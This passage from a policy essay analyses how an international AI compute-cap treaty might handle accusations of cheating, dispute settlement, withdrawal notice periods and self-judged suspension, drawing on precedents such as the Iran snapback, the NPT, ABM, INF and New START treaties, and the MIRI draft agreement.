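Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave their own notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed at least nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's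 *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. The European Union and Britain began applying them again within days.

Iran denied any breach and called any return of the sanctions "legally void", according to Prothom Alo's *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails* (2025). Russia saw no legal or procedural basis for the notice and accused the three European governments of being "chronic violators" of the deal themselves. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its own compliance. A document that the United Nations circulated in 2025 also contains the procedural objection that the process had to start with a participant's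 referral of the alleged failure, not a notice to the Council. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant who believed there was significant non-performance.

Britain was probably right about the wording. Resolution 2231 relies on the notifying state's belief that a breach has occurred and does not require anyone to check that belief. The European case was stronger than this minimum because the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented Iran's excess enrichment for years, but the mechanism would have worked just as well with weak evidence.

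For that reason it would work badly for a compute cap between the United States and China. Either could punish the other on an unproven accusation, which is close to letting either end the agreement at will. The treaty would also need penalties to restore, and no UN sanctions on AI exist today. If all the members had lifted export controls on AI chips in return for the cap, those controls could return automatically. Starting the 30 days only after a technical agency had confirmed the facts would reduce the risk of abuse. Even then, three thousand H100s could reach the draft's limit three times during the delay, so the treaty would have to require the accused to halt the suspicious work in the meantime.

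### Why declaring a suspension does not remove the tribunal

A state that expected to lose might try to avoid a ruling by declaring the treaty suspended and then arguing that its dispute clause is suspended too. The International Court rejected this argument in the dispute over Indian airspace mentioned earlier.

In March 1971 Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council that India had violated both aviation treaties by barring Pakistani civil aircraft a month earlier, after hijackers diverted an Indian airliner to Pakistan. India answered that the Council had no jurisdiction, for three reasons:

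- The treaties had ended or been suspended when the two countries fought in 1965. A special arrangement had replaced them in 1966, and under it Pakistani aircraft needed permission.
- Pakistan's part in the hijacking was a material breach, which entitled India under general international law to suspend the treaties.
- The Council could decide only disputes about the treaties' "interpretation or application". A dispute about whether a treaty had ended was neither.

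The Council rejected these objections in July 1971, and India appealed. In August 1972 the International Court of Justice ruled against India by 14 votes to 2. The validity of India's suspension of the treaties was one of the questions in dispute, so India could not stop the Council from considering that question by asserting that the suspension was valid. The court observed that a jurisdictional clause may exist precisely to allow the validity of a suspension to be tested.

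The court's answer on material breach matters most for accusations of cheating. Deciding whether Pakistan had committed a material breach meant interpreting the treaties to determine which provisions were essential to their purpose, so India's accusation brought the dispute within the clause India was trying to escape. A government that suspends a compute cap over an alleged material breach would face the same difficulty if the cap's dispute clause used these common words.

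Pakistan argued that India could not rely on the treaties to bring an appeal, since India itself claimed they were suspended. The court rejected this too, by 13 votes to 3, because a state should be able to use a dispute clause without giving up its case on the main question.

In 2020 the court applied the same reasoning to countermeasures. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017 and defended this as a response to Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. They argued that the ICAO Council could not judge a dispute that was really about terrorism. SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher, reports that the court rejected this argument, relying on the 1972 judgment.

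Neither judgment settled whether the airspace closure was lawful. In the Indian case, more than seventeen months passed between Pakistan's complaint and a ruling that confirmed only that the ICAO Council could hear it. The Council never decided the complaint, because the two governments dropped the dispute in 1976. A state can therefore delay a decision considerably by disputing jurisdiction, even if it loses on that question.

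The rule also matters only if the agreement has a dispute clause to protect. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI of their MIRI draft gives no court jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction over disputes with other states. A state that declared a suspension under the draft would still answer to the Executive Council, where the United States and China can each block a finding.

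### A standing panel of experts

A standing panel could provide the impartial finding that a divided council cannot. The treaty would name the panel's members, perhaps nine specialists in computing and verification, before any dispute arose. The panel would answer narrow questions, such as whether a given cluster performed more than 10^24 FLOP of training between two dates, and state how confident it was. Governments would decide the consequences.

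Appointing the panel's members early would save time, because an accused state can delay a panel for months by arguing over who should sit on it. The panel could also apply one counting formula to every country and publish its reasoning so that outside experts could look for mistakes. It would be more credible than an accuser's intelligence agency, and much faster than a court if inspectors had already collected meter readings and job records.

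The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria shows why the voting rule for creating an investigative body matters. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the chemical weapons inspectorate to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. Russia has no veto among the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who voted 82 to 24 the following June to let the inspectorate identify attackers itself. In 2020 the inspectorate's new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but other members relied on it when they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021.

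But critics of a panel can point out that Syria is much weaker than the United States or China, both of which have rejected international rulings against them. The United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case at the International Court in 1985 after losing on jurisdiction, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. China refused to join an arbitration brought by the Philippines over the South China Sea and rejected the award in 2016. A finding that either country had secretly trained a prohibited model would concern its security at least as directly. The White House's objection to "global governance" of AI suggests that it would resist even creating the panel.

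Panels have a more encouraging record in trade. At the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot veto it. The United States removed its steel tariffs in December 2003 after losing a case there, when the European Union was about to retaliate. But the United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing to that body. If a compute treaty let the United States or China block appointments to its panel, either could disable the panel in the same way, so panel members should stay in office until successors take over.

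Finding neutral members would also be difficult. Most people who have run very large training runs have worked for American or Chinese companies, and specialists from other countries may depend on the United States or China for chips or research money. A panel with equal numbers from each side could split evenly, and adding a neutral chair would put that person under heavy pressure.

A panel is still worth having if its findings are only advisory, because they can help states other than the accused decide how to respond. In the earlier example of a treaty among three states, C must choose between joining A's suspension and treating A's new training run as a breach. An independent finding about B's chips would give C a basis for that choice. It would also make a false accusation harder for A to justify acting on, since A could no longer claim that the facts were unknowable.

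## Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

A state that suspects cheating but cannot get a ruling may still be able to leave lawfully, because many treaties let a party withdraw without alleging or proving a violation. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, distinguishes this kind of exit from ending a treaty in response to a breach. The withdrawing state must follow the withdrawal clause, which usually requires several months' notice, and keep meeting its obligations until the notice period ends.

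Suppose the treaty in the opening case allows withdrawal on six months' notice, and the first state gives notice on 1 March because of the busy data centre. Even if the second state was only using its chips to answer users, the first state would probably be free of the cap on 1 September. But if it trained a model over the cap in June, it would breach the treaty and remain responsible for that breach after leaving. Helfer explains that a state that skips the required notice is still a party and may be in breach if it stops complying.

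When one party withdraws from a bilateral treaty, the treaty ends for both. A treaty with more parties normally continues among the rest, so another state that wanted to leave would have to give its own notice. If it gave notice a day after the first state, it would remain bound for a day longer.

### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties typically allow a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 contained such a clause, and later negotiators copied it with small changes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) did the same. This early draft would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the figure the MIRI draft later used. The table below breaks down the wording in Miotti's draft.

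| Words | What they require | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| "in exercising its national sovereignty" | No consent from other parties | Nobody |
| "if it decides" | A real decision by the state | The withdrawing state |
| "extraordinary events" | Something unusual, not just regret about a bad bargain | The withdrawing state |
| "related to the subject matter of the Treaty" | A link to what the treaty regulates | The withdrawing state, but others can dispute a weak link |
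| "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" | An existing danger to something vital, such as national security | The withdrawing state |
| "a statement of the extraordinary events" | Written reasons in the notice | Others can check that the reasons are there |
| "6 months after the date of receipt" | A fixed wait | Others can count the months |

Because the words "if it decides" come before all the conditions about events and interests, the clause is self-judging, meaning the withdrawing state decides whether the conditions are met. Other parties can still question its good faith. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state using a self-judging clause in a treaty on legal assistance had to act in good faith. A government would struggle to meet even that standard if it left a treaty capping compute over a dispute about steel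 tariffs, but would meet it easily if it left because a country outside the treaty was building an enormous data centre.

The clause is also easier to use than the plea of changed circumstances, because the events do not have to be unforeseen. A faster training algorithm could count as an extraordinary event even if everyone had expected one eventually.

According to Helfer, most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give reasons, but those in arms control treaties are among the few that do. Knowing the reasons lets other governments respond during the notice period. They might offer an inspection or a new assurance, and the state could then revoke its notice. The MIRI draft uses the same supreme-interests wording as those treaties but omits the required statement of events. The draft should include one, because other parties can hardly assess a state's good faith without knowing why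 it is leaving.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the extraordinary events that it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect two sites that North Korea called military. The United States, Britain and Russia, which hold the treaty's official documents, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but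 did not rule on whether the notice was valid. After talks with the United States, North Korea announced on 11 June that it was suspending the withdrawal, which would have taken effect the next day.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that about 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993, before it suspended its withdrawal, and that it therefore needed to wait only one more day. The treaty does not provide for pausing a notice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect. If the 1993 suspension counted as a revocation, North Korea had to give new notice and wait another three months.

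Even on the stricter view, the three months' notice that began with the new announcement ended in April 2003, and North Korea did not reverse its decision. Anyone who still considers it a party must therefore rely on some other defect, such as inadequate reasons or a failure to notify every party properly. The treaty's members have never collectively decided whether North Korea is still a party. At their conferences, the chair has set its nameplate aside to avoid the question.

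Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the United States and other states consider North Korea in violation of it. Scher and colleagues treat the withdrawal as real, and cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left. The resolution does not clearly support either view, since it demanded both that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and that it follow the rules that apply to the treaty's parties. The Council could impose sanctions whether or not North Korea was still a party, because its powers come from the UN Charter.

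A compute treaty could prevent disputes over how much notice remains by stating that a revoked or suspended notice lapses and that a later withdrawal needs a full new notice period. It would be harder to deal with the capabilities a state keeps when it leaves. North Korea left with a reactor and spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium, and three years later it tested a bomb. A state leaving a compute cap would likewise keep its chips unless the treaty required otherwise.

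### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Finke considers it similar to a compute cap because each side gave up a possible military advantage and accepted limits on future technology as well as existing weapons.

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave Russia the required six months' notice that it was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It said it was leaving because other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and some states were developing long-range missiles, and it did not accuse Russia of a breach. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

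A critic of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could have argued that a future attack had not yet jeopardised anything, and that experts had been discussing North Korean and Iranian missile programmes for years. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not call it unlawful. The United States stayed in the treaty until 13 June 2002, and two days later it began building silos for missile interceptors in Alaska. Because Russia accepted the American right to leave, nobody had to decide whether the reasons were good enough.

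In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and the United States stayed in the treaty. When the United States gave notice of withdrawal twelve years later, it did not allege a breach. A withdrawal clause is at least as useful to a state whose own interests have changed as to one whose rival has cheated.

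Even when a state withdraws lawfully, the other side may respond in other areas. On 14 June 2002 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had not yet entered into force. If a state lawfully left a compute cap, its rival might similarly stop cooperating on AI incidents or chip exports.

### Notice periods in the AI proposals

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight international agreements or pairs of agreements on arms and the environment. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most set out how one state can leave. The table compares several of them with the three AI proposals.

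| Agreement or proposal | When a state may give notice | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | At any time | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | At any time | 3 months | Nobody |
| Finke, 2026 | At any time | 4 months | Proposal only |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | At any time | 6 months | United States |
| Miotti, 2023 | At any time | 6 months | Proposal only |
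| MIRI draft, 2025 | At any time | 12 months | Proposal only |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | At any time | 12 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | After three years | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | From the end of 1934 | 2 years | Japan |

Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X requires three.

He bases his own figure on how quickly a competitor could build a data centre. In his scenario, a state outside the treaty has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in around four. A party that gave four months' notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free to train a larger model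 about when the competitor was ready.

The calculation depends on where the treaty sets its cap. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. By the earlier rule of thumb, a gigawatt could power roughly a million H100s, which would reach the MIRI draft's cap in about 42 minutes. An outsider with a thousand H100s in an existing building could exceed that cap within a month. Under the MIRI cap, Finke's reasoning would therefore support a notice period of weeks. He warns that four months could be too long if developers learn to build faster, and that the calculation would change if the parties could monitor or prevent construction outside the treaty.

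Finke compares his four-month figure with data from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which uses a random sample of 142 international agreements. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods for 86 of those agreements, so most of the 86 require longer notice. Four months would not be unusual, but the comparison cannot establish whether it suits AI, because the sample covers subjects from trade to human rights and most of the agreements are bilateral.

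Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period for a different reason, which was to allow time to make sure that the withdrawing state cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. In Finke's scenario, a competitor that built its data centre in four months could use it for eight more before a party leaving the MIRI agreement was free of its obligations. But the MIRI draft relies on members to stop a competitor outside the agreement, by force if necessary, rather than leave to compete with it.

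A long notice period is a problem for a state that is leaving because it thinks a rival is cheating. A rival with 3,000 hidden H100s could reach the draft's compute cap about 12 times during a four-month notice period and nearly 38 times during a 12-month one. The departing state would probably invoke the breach and try to suspend the treaty at once.

A state can also use the notice period to prepare. A cap on training does not by itself stop a state from buying chips, building data centres and collecting data, so a withdrawing state could do all three during the notice period and start training on the day the period ends. Finke raises the same problem about agreements that end on a fixed date. Negotiators could reduce the problem by freezing the withdrawing state's stock of chips from the day it gives notice.

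### Easy exit or hard exit

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Because governments do not know how a treaty will turn out, more of them will join, and accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when it goes badly. A state with a lawful way out also has less reason to stay and cheat in secret. This argument is strong for AI because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change within a year. For that reason, Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out.

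With a short notice period, the other parties cannot rely on a state that may soon withdraw. A government would hesitate to send its chips to a monitored facility, or to let its leading companies disperse their training teams, if its rival could resume training in four months. A state might also threaten to leave whenever it wanted concessions. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that long waits before withdrawal should make sudden opportunism less likely.

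Treaties have made exit harder in several ways. Huikuri (2023) gives the example of the Paris Agreement, which kept the United States in for more than three years after President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. An AI treaty could follow the Energy Charter Treaty by requiring inspections to continue for some years after withdrawal.

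Withdrawals are uncommon. Helfer reports that states withdrew 1,546 times between 1945 and 2004, but that only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements in the study, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way. This is more reassuring for a treaty with a hundred members of modest power than for a compute cap that depends on two rivals, since the departure of either would probably end the cap.

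States also seldom accept a treaty with no way out. Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60 per cent of their sample, though in fewer than half of the security agreements. But a treaty without such a clause may expire after a few years. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that only 13 agreements in a larger sample, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

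Finke's proposed agreement would include a withdrawal clause and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government that disliked the cap might then wait for the deadline instead of withdrawing early. The risk is that a party could end the cap by refusing to agree to anything.

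Finke prefers to omit the withdrawal clause when there is no outside competitor, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships. That treaty is weak support for his view. It kept its members in for 14 years, but Japan gave notice at the first opportunity, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936. A long ban on withdrawal may only delay a member's departure until the ban ends.

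### Whether a departing state would give up its chips

The MIRI draft makes exit harder than any of the treaties above do. Under Article XV, a state that gives notice must spend the next 12 months helping the other parties confirm that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must move every chip cluster covered by the agreement, and any advanced chip-making equipment, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to protective actions, including military force, if credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence.

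MIRI's May guide calls this "orderly withdrawal", but the state would gain very little from it. It could stop attending meetings and paying its share of the costs, but it still could not do what the agreement had prohibited. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The closest precedent may be a 2009 Security Council resolution that encouraged countries exporting nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left its inspection agreement. That resolution covers only imported equipment, whereas the MIRI draft also covers chips that a state made itself.

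A small country that imports its chips might comply. In an online discussion of the draft, a co-author described the choice as joining and receiving chips to run existing models, or staying out and facing a chip shortage or disruption by the coalition. On that view, leaving would be unattractive. MIRI has likewise argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter states outside it.

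The reasoning is much weaker for the two countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China has a growing domestic supply, so neither would depend on the coalition in the same way. If either decided that its survival required more powerful AI, handing over its chips would defeat the purpose of leaving. It would more likely give notice and keep its chips, or stay in the agreement and cheat.

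Refusal during the 12-month notice period would be a breach, because the state would still be a party. But the draft does not remove a departing state from the Executive Council, so the United States or China could still block a finding against itself. The departing power could also veto every proposed destination for its chips, though it would still have to disable them. Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly avoids this problem by putting an international agency in charge of the removal. Neither version explains how inspectors would take chips from a nuclear power that refused to give them up.

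Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger methods, including hardware that would let other parties shut down a departing state's chips, but left them out of the draft. In the online discussion, one author expected governments to negotiate heavily over the withdrawal terms and, citing a lack of expertise, expressed little confidence in the draft's terms.

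A more modest clause could require a departing state to return the chips it had received through the agreement, keep the rest under seal during the notice period, and accept inspections for a few years afterwards. This would not stop a determined superpower from resuming training, but the other parties would know when it did. A government is also more likely to obey a clause that lets it keep its own hardware, and if it obeyed, the others would learn of its plans months earlier than if it cheated.

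## Suspension on one party's own judgment

A government that believes its rival is training a prohibited model will probably want to suspend the cap immediately rather than wait out a notice period. But the ordinary rules allow suspension only after an actual material breach, and in the opening case no independent party has confirmed one. The first state would be in a safer position if the treaty allowed it to suspend based on its own belief that a breach had occurred.

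### Clauses that make one party the judge

Supreme-interests clauses let a state judge for itself whether it may withdraw, and a suspension clause could be self-judging in the same way. As Schill and Briese (2009) explain in *If the State Considers*, negotiators usually achieve this by adding a few words such as "if it considers". A compute treaty could contain either of these sentences:

- A party may suspend the cap if another party has exceeded it.
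- A party may suspend the cap if it considers that another party has exceeded it.

The table shows the legal position of a state that suspends the cap under each.

| Wording | The rival exceeded the cap | The rival did not, but the accuser honestly believes it did | The rival did not, and the accuser knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if another party has exceeded it" | Lawful | Breach | Breach |
| "if it considers that another party has exceeded it" | Lawful | Lawful | Breach |

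Because of the words "it considers", the accused state, rather than the accuser, bears the consequences of an honest mistake. If the second state's chips were in fact only answering users, that state would have complied with the treaty but still lost its benefits, and it would have no claim against the first state.

International courts do not let a state be the sole judge of whether a treaty provision applies unless the treaty's wording gives it that right. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the United States relied on a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the court could decide what was necessary, because the exception did not say "considers necessary". Schill and Briese report that arbitrators took the same view when Argentina claimed the right to decide whether a similar exception covered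 its response to its economic crisis of 2001. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not give states that right either, so a government that suspends a treaty under it risks a later ruling that the suspension was unlawful.

### What good faith requires

The 2008 case between Djibouti and France shows how much a court can still review when a treaty does let a state rely on its own judgment. Djibouti had asked France for its file on the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate. Their treaty on legal assistance let either state refuse a request if it considered complying likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused in February 2005 because the file contained intelligence documents.

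In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ accepted that France had "a very considerable discretion", subject to good faith. The court checked that the right official had taken the decision and that her reasons were of a kind the clause allowed. It did not decide whether releasing the file would have harmed France. Her note did not make clear why France could not send part of the file, but the court accepted the later explanation from France's lawyers that intelligence material appeared throughout the file.

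France did lose on a smaller point, because the treaty required reasons for any refusal and the French ambassador had written only that France was unable to comply. According to the ICJ's summary of *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), citing the clause alone would not have been enough either. But France could still rely on the clause, and Djibouti won only a declaration that France had failed to give reasons. A state that suspended a compute cap without explanation might likewise face only a declaration, unless the treaty provided that a suspension without reasons had no effect.

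In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decided how much of a security clause a state may judge for itself. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. It relied on an exception in the main trade treaty for action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another international emergency. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision.

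The panel rejected that argument. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it, according to a summary by the Canadian Bar Association. Russia could define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith. Subject to the same duty, Russia alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019).

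Russia won the case. The panel had asked only whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to the emergency. *Separating the political from the economic*, an economic analysis of the dispute, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questioned Russia's good faith. A government that wanted to resume training for commercial reasons could probably pass the panel's test too, as long as its suspicion of cheating was plausible.

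Schill and Briese argue that courts should review self-judged decisions much as national courts review the discretion of government agencies, mainly by checking the procedure. In a dispute over a compute cap, a tribunal could ask whether the government had consulted its own experts, considered the accused state's explanation and given reasons. These checks would expose a crude pretext, but would not catch a government that followed every step and then interpreted doubtful evidence in its own favour.

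Negotiators could also divide the question as the WTO panel did. The treaty might let a party suspend the cap if an inspection has confirmed a prohibited run and the party considers suspension necessary for its security. Inspectors would then decide whether a violation had occurred, and each government would decide only how to respond.

### A right to judge and the power to act

When no court has jurisdiction over a treaty dispute, each government in practice has to form its own view of whether the treaty has been broken. Governments sometimes conclude from this that they are the judges of the breach, but their view can be wrong even if no court can rule on it.

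The American steel tariffs of 2018 illustrate the difference between having the power to keep a measure in place and having the right to do so. The United States defended the tariffs as a matter of national security that no panel could review. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on the Russian case, predicted that the United States would probably not comply with a ruling against them. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs, finding that no war or comparable emergency justified them. The Biden administration said it would not remove them in response.

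If a treaty gives one state the right to suspend on its own judgment, and that state does so honestly, the other state cannot treat the suspension as a breach. If the treaty gives no such right and the accusation is false, the suspension is itself a breach, and other parties have a legal reason to side with the accused state. This matters even if no court hears the case, because governments and chip suppliers will be deciding whom to support.

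### The argument for self-judged suspension

A supporter of self-judging clauses for AI could argue as follows:

1. A violation can be fast, and nobody can undo its results.
2. An impartial ruling takes longer than the violation.
3. No state will stake its security on a rival's vote.
4. Each party must therefore be free to suspend the cap on its own judgment.

The point about speed is largely correct. Three thousand H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap in ten days, and a government could copy the finished model in far less time. But one small secret run just above the cap would not be a catastrophe, because it would give a rival little that it did not already have. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing, and the draft lets people keep using it. Training by the accuser would also not undo the violation.

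A supporter can reply that this safety margin shrinks every year as algorithms improve. A government is also unlikely to discover a secret programme on its first day, so the training run it detects may be the tenth. Both replies are sound and give reasons to act quickly, but they do not show that starting training is the right action.

Rulings are slow. The Indus tribunal took sixteen months even though it was already sitting. But a treaty can require something faster, such as switching off the suspicious chips while inspectors investigate. This would stop the suspected run, whereas suspending the cap would let the accused party continue and allow the accuser to start a run of its own.

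One objection is that a guilty state would refuse to switch off its chips. A refusal would delay the accuser by a few days, but it would also be some evidence of a breach, since an innocent state would have less reason to refuse. The evidence would be imperfect, because an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect military secrets or keep a commercial service running. Compensating owners whose chips were found not to have been used in a breach would make the commercial excuse less convincing.

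The objection that a rival could block a finding is strong against the MIRI draft, which gives each of the two original Council members that power, but weaker against a standing panel that neither controls. Self-judgment also makes each state's security depend on its rival, in this case on the rival's honesty, because if the United States can release itself from the cap by accusing China, China can do the same by accusing the United States.

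Great powers might still prefer the risk that a rival will suspend the agreement on its own judgment, because each would keep control of its own response. They have accepted supreme-interests clauses in many arms control treaties, which let any party, including a rival, withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. But those clauses require notice, so they are a precedent for letting a state decide for itself to leave after some months, not immediately.

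The argument therefore supports a fast way to halt suspicious work more than a right to resume training on suspicion. It becomes much stronger if the accused party refuses to halt and no impartial body can act, which could easily happen under the MIRI draft.

### The INF Treaty

In at least two cases, a nuclear power has suspended an arms control treaty on its own judgment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed withdrawal on six months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and its inspections ended in 2001.

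The United States raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well above 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile land launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile land-based missile with a prohibited range.

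Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, saying that nobody could judge the missile's range by looking at it. Russia also accused the United States of violations, saying that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that the target missiles in American defence tests had prohibited ranges, and that armed drones were cruise missiles under the treaty's definition.

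Under the treaty, these disputes went to a commission of the two parties, which could discuss them but not rule on them. On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and NATO's foreign ministers declared the same day that Russia was in violation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing a material breach, and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

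The American accusation was probably true. The Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently, and all NATO allies endorsed the accusation. But the United States never published the flight data, so outsiders had to rely on governments that had seen secret evidence.

The United States had another reason to leave, because China was not a party and had built a large force of missiles in the prohibited range. President Trump cited China as well as Russia when he first announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty. An accusation can therefore be true and also serve the accuser's other interests, and a tribunal that asked only whether the United States honestly believed its claim would have found that it did.

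Suspending the treaty let the United States begin work on land-based missiles before its withdrawal took effect. In March 2019 the Pentagon said it was starting to make parts for them, which it said the treaty had prohibited until the suspension. On 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher was from the same family as those in Romania, and Russia cited this as proof of its own complaint. A state that suspended a compute cap could likewise start a large training run before its notice period ended.

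The case only weakly supports the argument that states need to suspend treaties on their own judgment because violations happen quickly. More than four years passed between the public accusation and the suspension. That was enough time for a tribunal to hear the dispute and rule, but there was no tribunal that both parties had agreed to obey.

### New START

When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the treaty's main limits. These allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The treaty took effect in February 2011, and Russia and the United States extended it for five years in 2021.

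The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to let inspections resume. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation on 8 February in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023). On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, as Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* notes.

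Russia gave several reasons:

- It accused the United States of a material breach. Arms Control Today's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* recounts Russia's long-standing complaint that the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear roles in ways that Russia could not confirm.
- It said that Western sanctions prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.
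- It claimed a "fundamental change in circumstances" because of American hostility and the war in Ukraine, as Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported.

Russia's complaint about conversions concerned an essential limit. The United States declared almost exactly 800 launchers, so if the 97 converted ones still counted, it was over the limit. But Russia had complained about the conversions for years and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, so it is hard to see why they justified suspension two years later.

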